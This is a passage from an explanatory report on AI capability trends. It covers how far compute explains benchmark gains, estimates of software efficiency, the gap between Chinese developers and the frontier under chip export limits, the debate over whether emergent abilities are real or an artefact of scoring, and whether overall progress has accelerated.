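| Remainder | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded separately) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

In the first comparison, extra compute accounts for more than the whole gain. In the second, Nvidia's Minitron 4B slightly outperformed Google's older Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute. Shared progress and the developer's own methods contributed roughly equally to this result. When smaller developers are included, the compute needed to reach 15% fell by a factor of nearly 8,000.

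The remainder of −1.3 for GPT-4.5 is doubtful because it depends on an uncertain estimate of the model's compute. OpenAI has not published the model's size, and Mertens and colleagues relied on an outside estimate that implies 10^27.6 FLOP, about 5,000 times as much as Llama 2 70B. Other sources suggest far less. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* puts GPT-4.5's pre-training compute at ten times GPT-4's. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that each GPT generation was about 100 times larger than the last and that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. That puts GPT-4 near 10²⁵ FLOP and GPT-4.5, at ten times as much, near 10²⁶. With 10²⁶ FLOP and the same coefficient, compute adds 1.7 (about two thirds of the gain) instead of 2.9, and the remainder almost disappears.

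Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the outside estimates. The best model in the last period was then DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73.2% with about 80 times the compute of Llama 2 70B. The log-odds rose by 1.8, and compute accounted for 1.5 of that, or about four fifths. Compute remains the largest factor, but the data don't support a range as narrow as "80% to 90%".

Developers differed greatly in how efficiently they used compute. A small developer would have needed 61 times as much compute as Microsoft for the same score, but only 2.3 times as much as DeepSeek. Microsoft's Phi models were trained partly on machine-written text, and the regression does not count the compute of the model that wrote it. Efficiency also varied widely among models from a single developer, with a 41-fold difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles. On a test of competition mathematics,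 that difference was 186-fold, which suggests that some developers had aimed their training at mathematics.

### One scale for many benchmarks

A developer can train for a single exam, and most exams soon become too easy to separate the best models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places models and benchmarks on one scale. They assume that

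score = σ(α × (C_m − D))

C_m is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

In an invented example, two benchmarks have α = 2, but the easy one has difficulty 1 and the hard one has difficulty 3. When a model's capability rises from 1 to 2, its score rises from 50% to 88% on the easy benchmark and from 2% to 12% on the hard one. When capability rises from 2 to 3, the easy score gains only 10 points and the hard score gains 38. Capability rises by the same amount both times, but progress appears to slow down on the easy benchmark and speed up on the hard one.

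Two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They fitted a capability for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, to match these scores as closely as possible. The fit uses no release dates or compute figures, so any relation found between these and capability was not assumed in advance.

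Epoch AI's capability scores use arbitrary units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Each model needs at least four benchmark scores. A model's estimate can shift when new benchmarks or other models are added, even if the model has no new results.

Ho and colleagues compared capability with compute inside three families of Meta's Llama models, each family trained with a single recipe. On average, capability rose by 0.168 on their scale for each unit increase in the natural log of compute, so ten times the compute added 0.39. For comparison, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

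### One ability or many

A single number predicts most results fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the method explained 81% of the variation on average. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

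The correlation between models' scores on different tests is weaker evidence of general ability than it looks, because much of it would arise anyway. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on practically any test, so a set of models that spans many years gives high correlations whatever the reason for the improvement.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for further dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation between models. The first component captured about half the variation and gave similar positive weights to many benchmarks. The second was borderline significant. It was high for models that did well at operating computers and badly at video and advanced mathematics, and the five highest values all belonged to versions of Anthropic's Claude.

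The essay offers two explanations for the dominant first component. One underlying ability may affect every score, or many unrelated abilities may rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each. The benchmark scores would look almost the same either way, but in the second case more compute would improve a skill only if the developer also supplied training data for it. Claude's profile is weak evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. Developers also spend large sums on specialised training tasks, which suggests that they don't expect transfer alone to be enough.

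An unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for would be a better test. Outsiders can't tell which tasks would qualify, because they don't know what developers trained the models on.

Leading models still have uneven profiles. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives these scores from September 2026:

| Model | General | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
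| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

Astra's mathematics score of 170 means that it did as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 170. It led overall and set a record in mathematics, but it trailed Claude in software engineering. These differences are modest because the best general score has been rising by 14 points a year. At that rate, Astra's 6-point gap between mathematics and software engineering equals about five months of progress.

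Improvements from one version to the next are uneven too. In tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra scored 69% on automating business workflows, compared with 60% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On long office tasks, its analysis improved but its presentation got worse. On a knowledge test, its hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% while its accuracy rose only modestly, so most of the improvement came from making up fewer answers.

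The unevenness is much greater outside the usual benchmarks. Astra did far worse than people on Scale Labs' visual exam and struggled with precise robot movements. An index built mainly from tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning gives little weight to these weaknesses.

### How fast software improves

Software progress here means the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, whether from better algorithms or better data. Ho and colleagues estimated it from the part of capability that training compute does not explain. Among leading models, this part rose by 0.297 a year. Capability rises by 0.168 per unit of ln C, where C is training compute, so the same yearly gain from compute alone would have required multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

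The answer is very sensitive to the 0.168 figure because it is part of an exponent. Using the Llama family alone gives about 5× a year, and using Llama 2 alone gives about 4×. Using Llama 3.1 alone, where extra compute helped less, gives about 20×.

*The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI, collects other estimates, including ones by Scher and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. The ranges in the table are not strictly comparable, because some are 95% intervals, some are 80% intervals and one is the spread of results.

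| Estimate | Factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 (pre-training only) | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 | 2–40 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6 | 2–50 |
| Ho and colleagues, following the cheapest model at each level | 10 | 2–400 |
| Ho and colleagues, ordinary regression | 20 | 7–40 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 | 2–200 |
| Anson Ho's overall guess, 2026 | 10 | 2–50 |

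Ho's guess is higher than the 3× a year on Epoch AI's dashboard partly because it includes later training stages such as reinforcement learning, for which almost no public compute figures exist. With physical compute growing 5× a year, his range means effective compute could be growing 10× to 250× a year.

Some of the methods can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Grok 4 was probably just inefficient, but treating the difference as a trend would imply a 5-fold efficiency gain every month, or roughly 240 million-fold a year.

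Differences between laboratories cause a related error. If the early models come from inefficient developers and the later ones from efficient developers, the difference between developers looks like progress over time. Ho reports Whitfill's argument that the 2024 estimate, which assumed equally good software at every laboratory, could overstate the growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

The regression by Mertens and colleagues, which allows for lasting differences between developers, gives a gain of 7.5× between the first and last periods. The midpoints of these periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the average gain is 3.5× a year. However, the whole gain came between the first and second periods. For only the larger models from major developers, the same calculation gives 51× instead of 7.5×, because the compute coefficient in the denominator is smaller.

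Better data may account for much of the measured progress, as the small-scale experiments with older and newer text collections also suggest. Ho doubts that design changes alone could raise efficiency 10× a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies a million-fold gain between two models with fairly similar designs. Some of the remaining progress may come from the few algorithms whose benefit grows with scale.

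Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, inflates the figures further. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The usual method counts this as a gain of more than 30×, although the small model could not have been made without the large one. The result shows how little compute a developer needs to copy an ability, but it is much weaker evidence of the compute needed to reach a new one.

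A 2026 essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, is more sceptical. It estimates that better learning algorithms, apart from the transformer and its proper tuning, have contributed a gain of less than 10× in total since 2018, or roughly 30% a year. It also warns of double counting. Suppose a developer buys more chips, utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, and engineers bring it back to 60%. Treating the restored utilisation as a 1.5× software gain, while also counting all the new chips as extra compute, counts the same improvement twice.

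One check on the essay's view is nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. The essay's rough split is 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from better data. Excluding hardware, the cost fell 100-fold, or 1.9× a year.

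Ho's own example gives a somewhat faster rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, which works out at 2× to 5× a year. Both examples start from old, small models and use a narrow set of tests. They make "several times a year" believable but don't show whether the figure is nearer 2 or 10.

### Why these comparisons cannot prove cause

A company with more money buys more chips, hires better researchers and pays for better data. Suppose ten times the compute by itself adds 0.5 to the log-odds, and the better data that usually come with it add another 0.3. A regression with no measure of data quality will put the effect of compute at 0.8. The developer term removes only differences between developers that stay constant over time, so it can't correct for a company whose data and compute improve together.

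Good recipes can also attract compute, because developers test recipes on small models and spend large budgets on the ones that work. Developers may never release unsuccessful large models, and their absence makes compute look more dependable than it is. Newer models also tend to use more compute, which makes its effect hard to separate from the effect of everything else the field learned in the meantime.

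Comparing models within one family avoids some of these problems, because the training recipe stays the same. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months. It then used the trend to predict the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and GPT-4.5 matched or exceeded the prediction. This suggests that extra pre-training still helped at that scale. But nearly two years passed between the two GPT models, so better software should have put GPT-4.5 well above a trend based on compute alone.

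### A better model from less compute

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5's final training run very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5's, breaking the pattern of ever larger runs. Yet GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the scale used by Ho and colleagues, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. If scores had risen with compute at the rate measured in the Llama families, a gain of that size would have required 28 times as much compute.

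Post-training, the training done after pre-training, explains most of this. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's example, a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give the same performance after only $20 million of pre-training.

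OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, the training tasks and the compute for experiments, and was under pressure from competitors, including Anthropic, whose smaller model already seemed better at programming. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI probably regarded this as a disaster for GPT-4.5.

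Developers could not repeat the saving for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would equal it after eight months, and any further increase would noticeably raise total training compute.

How much of GPT-5's gain is due to compute also depends on which compute one counts. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, even though the final training run took less. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, so it can also use more compute for each answer.

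A comparison over a longer period gives a quite different result from the regression. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. On Ho and colleagues' scale, o3 scored 0.91 higher than GPT-4. Tripling the compute would add 0.168 × ln 3, or 0.18, about a fifth of that gain.

The two results differ partly because Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models. Their comparison also starts from Llama 2 70B, which was trained with much less compute than GPT-4, even though GPT-4 was already available at the time. Training compute therefore explains most of the gain between the models they chose but little of the gain from GPT-4 to o3. The calculation for o3 assumes that compute helps OpenAI's models as much as it helped Meta's, and it leaves out the compute that o3 uses while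 reasoning.

### Chinese developers under chip limits

In October 2022, the US government restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training language models (Meinhardt, Nong et al., *Beyond DeepSeek*). Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to the American frontier since then, although they should have fallen behind if compute largely determines capability. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, attributes the small gap to China's habit of publishing models openly, which lets developers build on one another's work.

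Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

A seven-month lag is roughly what we would expect from a tenfold disadvantage in compute. A model trained with the same recipe and a tenth of the compute scores 0.39 lower on Ho and colleagues' scale. The frontier rose by 0.55 a year on that scale, so the difference equals about eight months of progress, or six to ten depending on the Llama family. The agreement may be partly luck, because the tenfold figure covers total spending by a few companies, not the training runs of the models compared.

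Individual models can do much better than this. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks within months. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of its speculative figure for o1. At 10× a year, four months of software progress would reduce the compute needed only by a factor of about two, so either the figure for o1 is too high or DeepSeek achieved the rest of the tenfold reduction in some other way.

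Epoch AI considers three ways to make up for a lack of chips. Inventing better methods seems unlikely to favour the developer with fewer chips, since testing new methods also takes compute. Copying published or leaked ideas helps, but the leader can copy ideas too, and a new training run still takes months. Distillation is the most promising, because it benefits the follower more than the leader. Epoch AI tentatively judges that it reduces a tenfold disadvantage several-fold without removing it.

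Distilled abilities can also be narrow. When DeepSeek trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on R1's output, it kept 86% of R1's score on the MATH benchmark, but only 47% on graduate-level science and 36% on the harder AIME competition. A follower that comes close to the leader on a few benchmarks may therefore be further behind than it appears. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, many of them Chinese, train more aggressively for benchmarks.

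The export limits are an imperfect experiment. Chinese companies could still smuggle chips or rent them abroad, and they differ from American companies in pay, data and aims. They could also learn from models that American developers had trained with far more compute. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's output, and MiniMax may have obtained as much as 100 billion tokens this way. The small gap therefore can't show how well Chinese developers would have done if no one else had had more compute.

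## Do single abilities appear suddenly as compute grows?

An index such as the ECI can rise steadily even if the individual abilities it reflects appear suddenly. A sudden ability is hard to prepare for because smaller models show no sign of it. The dispute over whether abilities appear this way began with a 2022 paper by Wei, Tay and colleagues. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it.

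### The original claim

Wei and colleagues collected published results on eight tasks from five families of language models. The models saw at most a few worked examples in the prompt and had no training on the task itself. As training compute grew, scores typically stayed at the level of random guessing, sometimes over several orders of magnitude of compute, and then rose steeply.

| Task | First model to do clearly better than guessing | Training compute (FLOP) |
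|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² |
| MMLU | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering truthfully where GPT-3 models fail (TruthfulQA) | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last task shows that a flat curve can be misleading. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded with about eight times as much compute and no major change of design.

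Wei and colleagues thought better data could lower these thresholds. This soon happened with MMLU, where Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the largest GPT-3 with less compute.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. A sum usually counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it completes a task of L steps with probability p^L. The table gives the results for ten steps.

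| Step accuracy | Chance of completing all ten steps | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

A model with a step accuracy of 0.60 would more often than not score zero on a test of 100 such tasks, so it would seem to lack the ability. The last column counts partial success, so it shows progress that the middle column does not show.

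Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they scored each answer by how many tokens had to change to make it correct, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under the original all-or-nothing rule. They also made image-recognition networks appear to improve suddenly by giving credit only when a network classified several images in a row correctly.

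They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. More than 92% of the abilities Wei had listed as emergent on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules. One was exact match, and the other gave full credit on a multiple-choice question if the model gave the correct option the highest probability. The second rule also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. A model that gives the correct option 30% scores nothing if the others get 40%, 20% and 10%, but gets full marks if they get 24%, 23% and 23%. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies these shifts in probability among the wrong options as the reason multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast.

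*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) found the same effect in newer models. The 19 models tested scored near zero on multi-step problems up to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and scores rose sharply beyond that. Yet a trend fitted to the weaker models predicted the stronger models' performance at every step except the last, which in one set of problems was a simple division. The paper attributes this pattern to errors that accumulate across the steps.

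### When the whole task matters

A smooth rise in step accuracy matters little to someone who needs the whole task done. A program with one wrong line, for example, may not run. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make this objection to Schaeffer and colleagues in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, noting that in many practical settings the measure people care about is itself all-or-nothing. A rise in whole-task success from 11% to 90% can make a useless tool useful, even if step accuracy rose smoothly.

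How suddenly success on a multi-step task rises depends on how quickly the individual steps improve. Suppose ten times the compute halves the error rate on each step. Raising per-step success from 80% to 95% then takes 100 times the compute, and success on a ten-step task rises from 11% to 60%. This rise is steep but continuous, and a developer who measured per-step success could anticipate it.

The effect is larger for longer tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps H that a model can complete with success rate s:

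H = ln s / ln p

For a success rate of one half, the manageable task length H is about 7 steps at a step accuracy of 0.9, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. Raising step accuracy from 0.99 to 0.999, a gain of less than one percentage point, therefore makes the manageable task ten times as long. According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), if step error falls as a power of compute and compute grows exponentially over time, the manageable length also grows exponentially.

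The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant and that one error ruins the task. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by having models keep a running total of numbers from a list in the prompt, which takes no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were almost perfect on the first step. At a constant 99% accuracy, they would have had an even chance of reaching step 69 without an error, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 steps. Models made more mistakes once they had already made some. Larger models lasted longer but still had this problem, while reasoning models largely avoided it. Good performance on short tests can therefore overstate how well a model will do on long tasks.

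### Thresholds in the loss

The way a test is scored does not explain every sudden jump in ability. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted scores against pre-training loss instead of compute. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and used 12 benchmarks to test versions saved during training.

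On eight benchmarks, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), all three models performed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to improve. Models of different sizes followed the same curve, so a small model with enough training could cross the threshold too.

Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for the two exams with measures that give partial credit. The probability that the models gave to the correct answer also stayed flat until the threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, improved earlier, but only because the models became less confident in their guesses. Before the threshold, they did no better than the 0.75 that a model would get by giving each of four options 25% (0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75). This weakens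 one of Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, in which the jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score.

Other researchers have found similar thresholds. Snell and colleagues saw that improvement on MMLU and on a test of common sense still began suddenly when they measured the probability of the correct answer. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), small models of nearly all sizes learned to resume a sequence they had seen earlier when their loss fell to about the same level. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of measure explains some but not all reported jumps.

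The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to Du and colleagues' text and tokeniser (the program that divides text into tokens), because both affect the loss. Scores began to improve at the threshold and rose gradually after it, so an ability can begin to appear without earlier signs and still need much more compute to become useful.

### Different outcomes at the same size

Most scaling studies train one model of each size, so they can't distinguish an effect of size from luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. The models trained on numbers with up to 35 digits and were tested on numbers with 40.

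At many network sizes, some runs learned a method that worked on longer numbers, while the others failed almost completely. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs and the average score rose gradually, but the most common score jumped once successes outnumbered failures.

Training only one model per size can make gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and a successful model scores 100 while a failed one scores zero. The average score rises by 20 points with each increase in size. But a researcher who trains one model per size might see 0, 0, 100, 100, 100 and conclude that there is a threshold at the third size. Another might find it at the second. The same caution applies to the threshold that Generalist reported for GEN-0, unless the company repeated its runs.

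The split remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on the loss. However, some thresholds did depend on size. Single-layer networks never learned to handle longer numbers, no matter how wide they were. Successful runs first appeared at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

Repeating a large pre-training run 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues randomly reset part of the last layers of Qwen2.5 language models and retrained the models on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 10% exam questions, the 0.5-billion-parameter versions split into a group with almost no correct answers and a group at 25% or above. The 1.5-billion-parameter versions all reached roughly 25% or more. Guessing gives 25%, so the models differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format.

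In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside a model when an ability appears. They used Pythia models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the prompt. The probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two saved versions, at a different point for each seed. All ten models learned the task at each of the two largest sizes, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

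At the time of the jump, some of the network's attention heads began to focus on the previous token or on the token to be copied. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump and inserted them into the version of the network from just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, which is strong evidence that learning which tokens to attend to had been the obstacle. Their main tests used single prompts and small models, so they don't show that complex abilities such as programming arise in the same way.

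### Delayed generalisation

Networks can also improve suddenly on new examples long after mastering the training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues described this in 2022 in small networks trained on artificial problems, and called it grokking. Such a network answers every training example correctly while doing no better than chance on new ones. With much more training on the same examples, its accuracy on new ones rises to nearly 100%.

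The usual explanation is that the network first memorises the answers and only later relies on a general rule. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) describe this as a competition between a dense part of the network and a sparse one. Extra training steps can therefore help the network generalise even when its training score cannot improve further.

Large language models, by contrast, usually see most of their text only once or a few times and do not come close to memorising all of it. But Du and colleagues suggest that a model may have fully fitted some patterns, such as addition, while still learning the rest. If so, individual skills could appear by grokking during ordinary pre-training, though their experiments do not test this.

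Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used measurements inside the network to predict when sudden abilities would appear in grokking experiments and small language models. In one test, 30 transformers with identical settings learned at different times to continue repeated sequences. Howe recorded when each one formed an attention head that looks at the previous token, a building block of this ability. The order in which these heads formed matched the order in which the ability appeared almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.977), and the median warning was 975 steps, or about 15% of training. The method works only for abilities whose building blocks researchers already know.

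### Forecasts and their outcomes

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes one of the first public forecasts of this kind. Before training finished, OpenAI predicted how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one whose results the report shows. But smaller models could already solve some of these problems, and a sudden ability would be more likely to appear among the hardest ones. The report also describes a surprise on a task called Hindsight Neglect, where GPT-4 reversed a trend of larger models doing worse than smaller ones.

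Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, forecast performance on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They summarised each model's results on ordinary benchmarks in three numbers and, for each task, fitted an S-shaped curve to predict a model's score from those numbers. For the two language tasks, they fitted the curves to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, and for arithmetic they lowered the limit to a quarter of that.

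They published the curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions were accurate, while forecasts from training compute alone were much worse. With dozens of models on the graph instead of about five, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth curves.

To predict the emergent ability in a new model, the method needs that model's ordinary benchmark scores. A developer can estimate those scores from compute within one model family, but this adds another source of error. The forecast also requires weaker models that do at least slightly better than chance.

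Snell and colleagues tried to forecast abilities that existing models did not yet show. They fine-tuned versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of task data. Fine-tuning made the ability appear at a higher loss, and more data raised that loss further. They extended this trend back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to estimate the loss at which the ability would appear without fine-tuning, then checked the estimate against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

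All four estimates were within 0.1 of the true loss. On MMLU, the estimate could be made using models trained on 4.3 times less compute than the ability required. The factor was 3.9 for school mathematics, but only about 2 for the other two tasks. Training compute is growing 5× a year, so a factor of 4.3 gives eleven months' warning and a factor of 2 gives five months.

An error of 0.1 is still substantial, because with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, lowering the loss by 0.1 from its level at 10²² FLOP takes about eight times the compute. Many of the errors were much smaller, however, and the constants come from different text. Snell and colleagues also predicted that Llama 2 would begin to solve a difficult set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, but they could not check this because Meta's largest Llama 2 had 70 billion.

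These successes cover a small number of tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined earlier experimental results and found that performance on a task usually followed no predictable law. Some scores jumped, some fell before rising and some showed no trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites Lourie and colleagues' finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, and adds that better measures reduce this irregularity but do not remove it.

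### From one ability to many

A single skill can appear abruptly while general capability rises smoothly. If one of BIG-Bench's 200 or so tasks went from complete failure to complete success, the average score would rise by about half a percentage point. Many such jumps at different times add up to a smooth curve, as in Michaud and colleagues' model of discrete skills. Zhao and colleagues saw this contrast in language models, where the overall training loss varied smoothly between random seeds while the loss on exam questions split into separate groups.

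General capability could still jump if many abilities appeared together. Du and colleagues' four benchmarks started to improve at the same loss, so thresholds can coincide, but the scores then rose gradually. Abilities could also appear together because they share a prerequisite. A model that learns the multiple-choice format can go from almost no correct answers to 25% in all 57 MMLU subjects at once, without knowing any more about those subjects.

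## Trends over time: has overall progress sped up?

Single abilities can improve suddenly without changing the overall pace, so a general speed-up has to be visible in measures that combine many tasks over several years. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four such measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, a combination of several sets of mathematics problems, and WeirdML V2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, derives the time horizon from the length of the software tasks a model can complete. WeirdML V2 is a test in which models write machine-learning code. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure.

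| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Constant within each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Line with at most one bend | One or two joined lines | May change once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
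| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Rises at a pace that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | Grows by a constant factor each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

A curve with more constants can usually match past data more closely, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, measured its error over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated this. It also prepared the data in four ways, one of which interpolates between record scores so that frequent releases don't look like faster progress.

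Three of the measures showed acceleration, and across these three, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The jump shows in two models that OpenAI released two days apart in April 2025. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, scored 137.4 on the ECI, and the reasoning model o3 scored 146.8. At the non-reasoning rate of 6 points a year, that gap equals about 19 months of progress.

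WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on these conditions. But the data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so a change in pace could easily have gone undetected.

Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate because several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. Six months is too short to tell them apart. If one curve continues at 14 points a year while another starts at the same rate and speeds up by 4 points a year every year, they will differ by half a point after six months, which is far less than the uncertainty in a typical model's score, and by 8 points after two years.

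The three accelerating measures also rely heavily on mathematics and programming tasks. Both suit reinforcement learning, and developers have worked hard on them. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

### When the pace changed

In an earlier analysis, with data up to December 2025, Epoch AI fitted two lines that meet at a single bend to the ECI record. The best estimate for the bend was 8 April 2024, with the rate rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September. However, because the lines have to meet, this method cannot represent a sudden jump in scores, and a jump in September would probably move the estimated bend earlier.

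The comparison also depends on a slow period beforehand, which makes nearly any later period look fast. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus scored only 126.6 almost a year later.

The pace has since been steady. In November 2026, Epoch AI still found a linear trend of 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, which fits that rate. The index therefore shows that progress among public models sped up once, around 2024, with no sign that it has kept accelerating.

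### Task length as a measure

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then had models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

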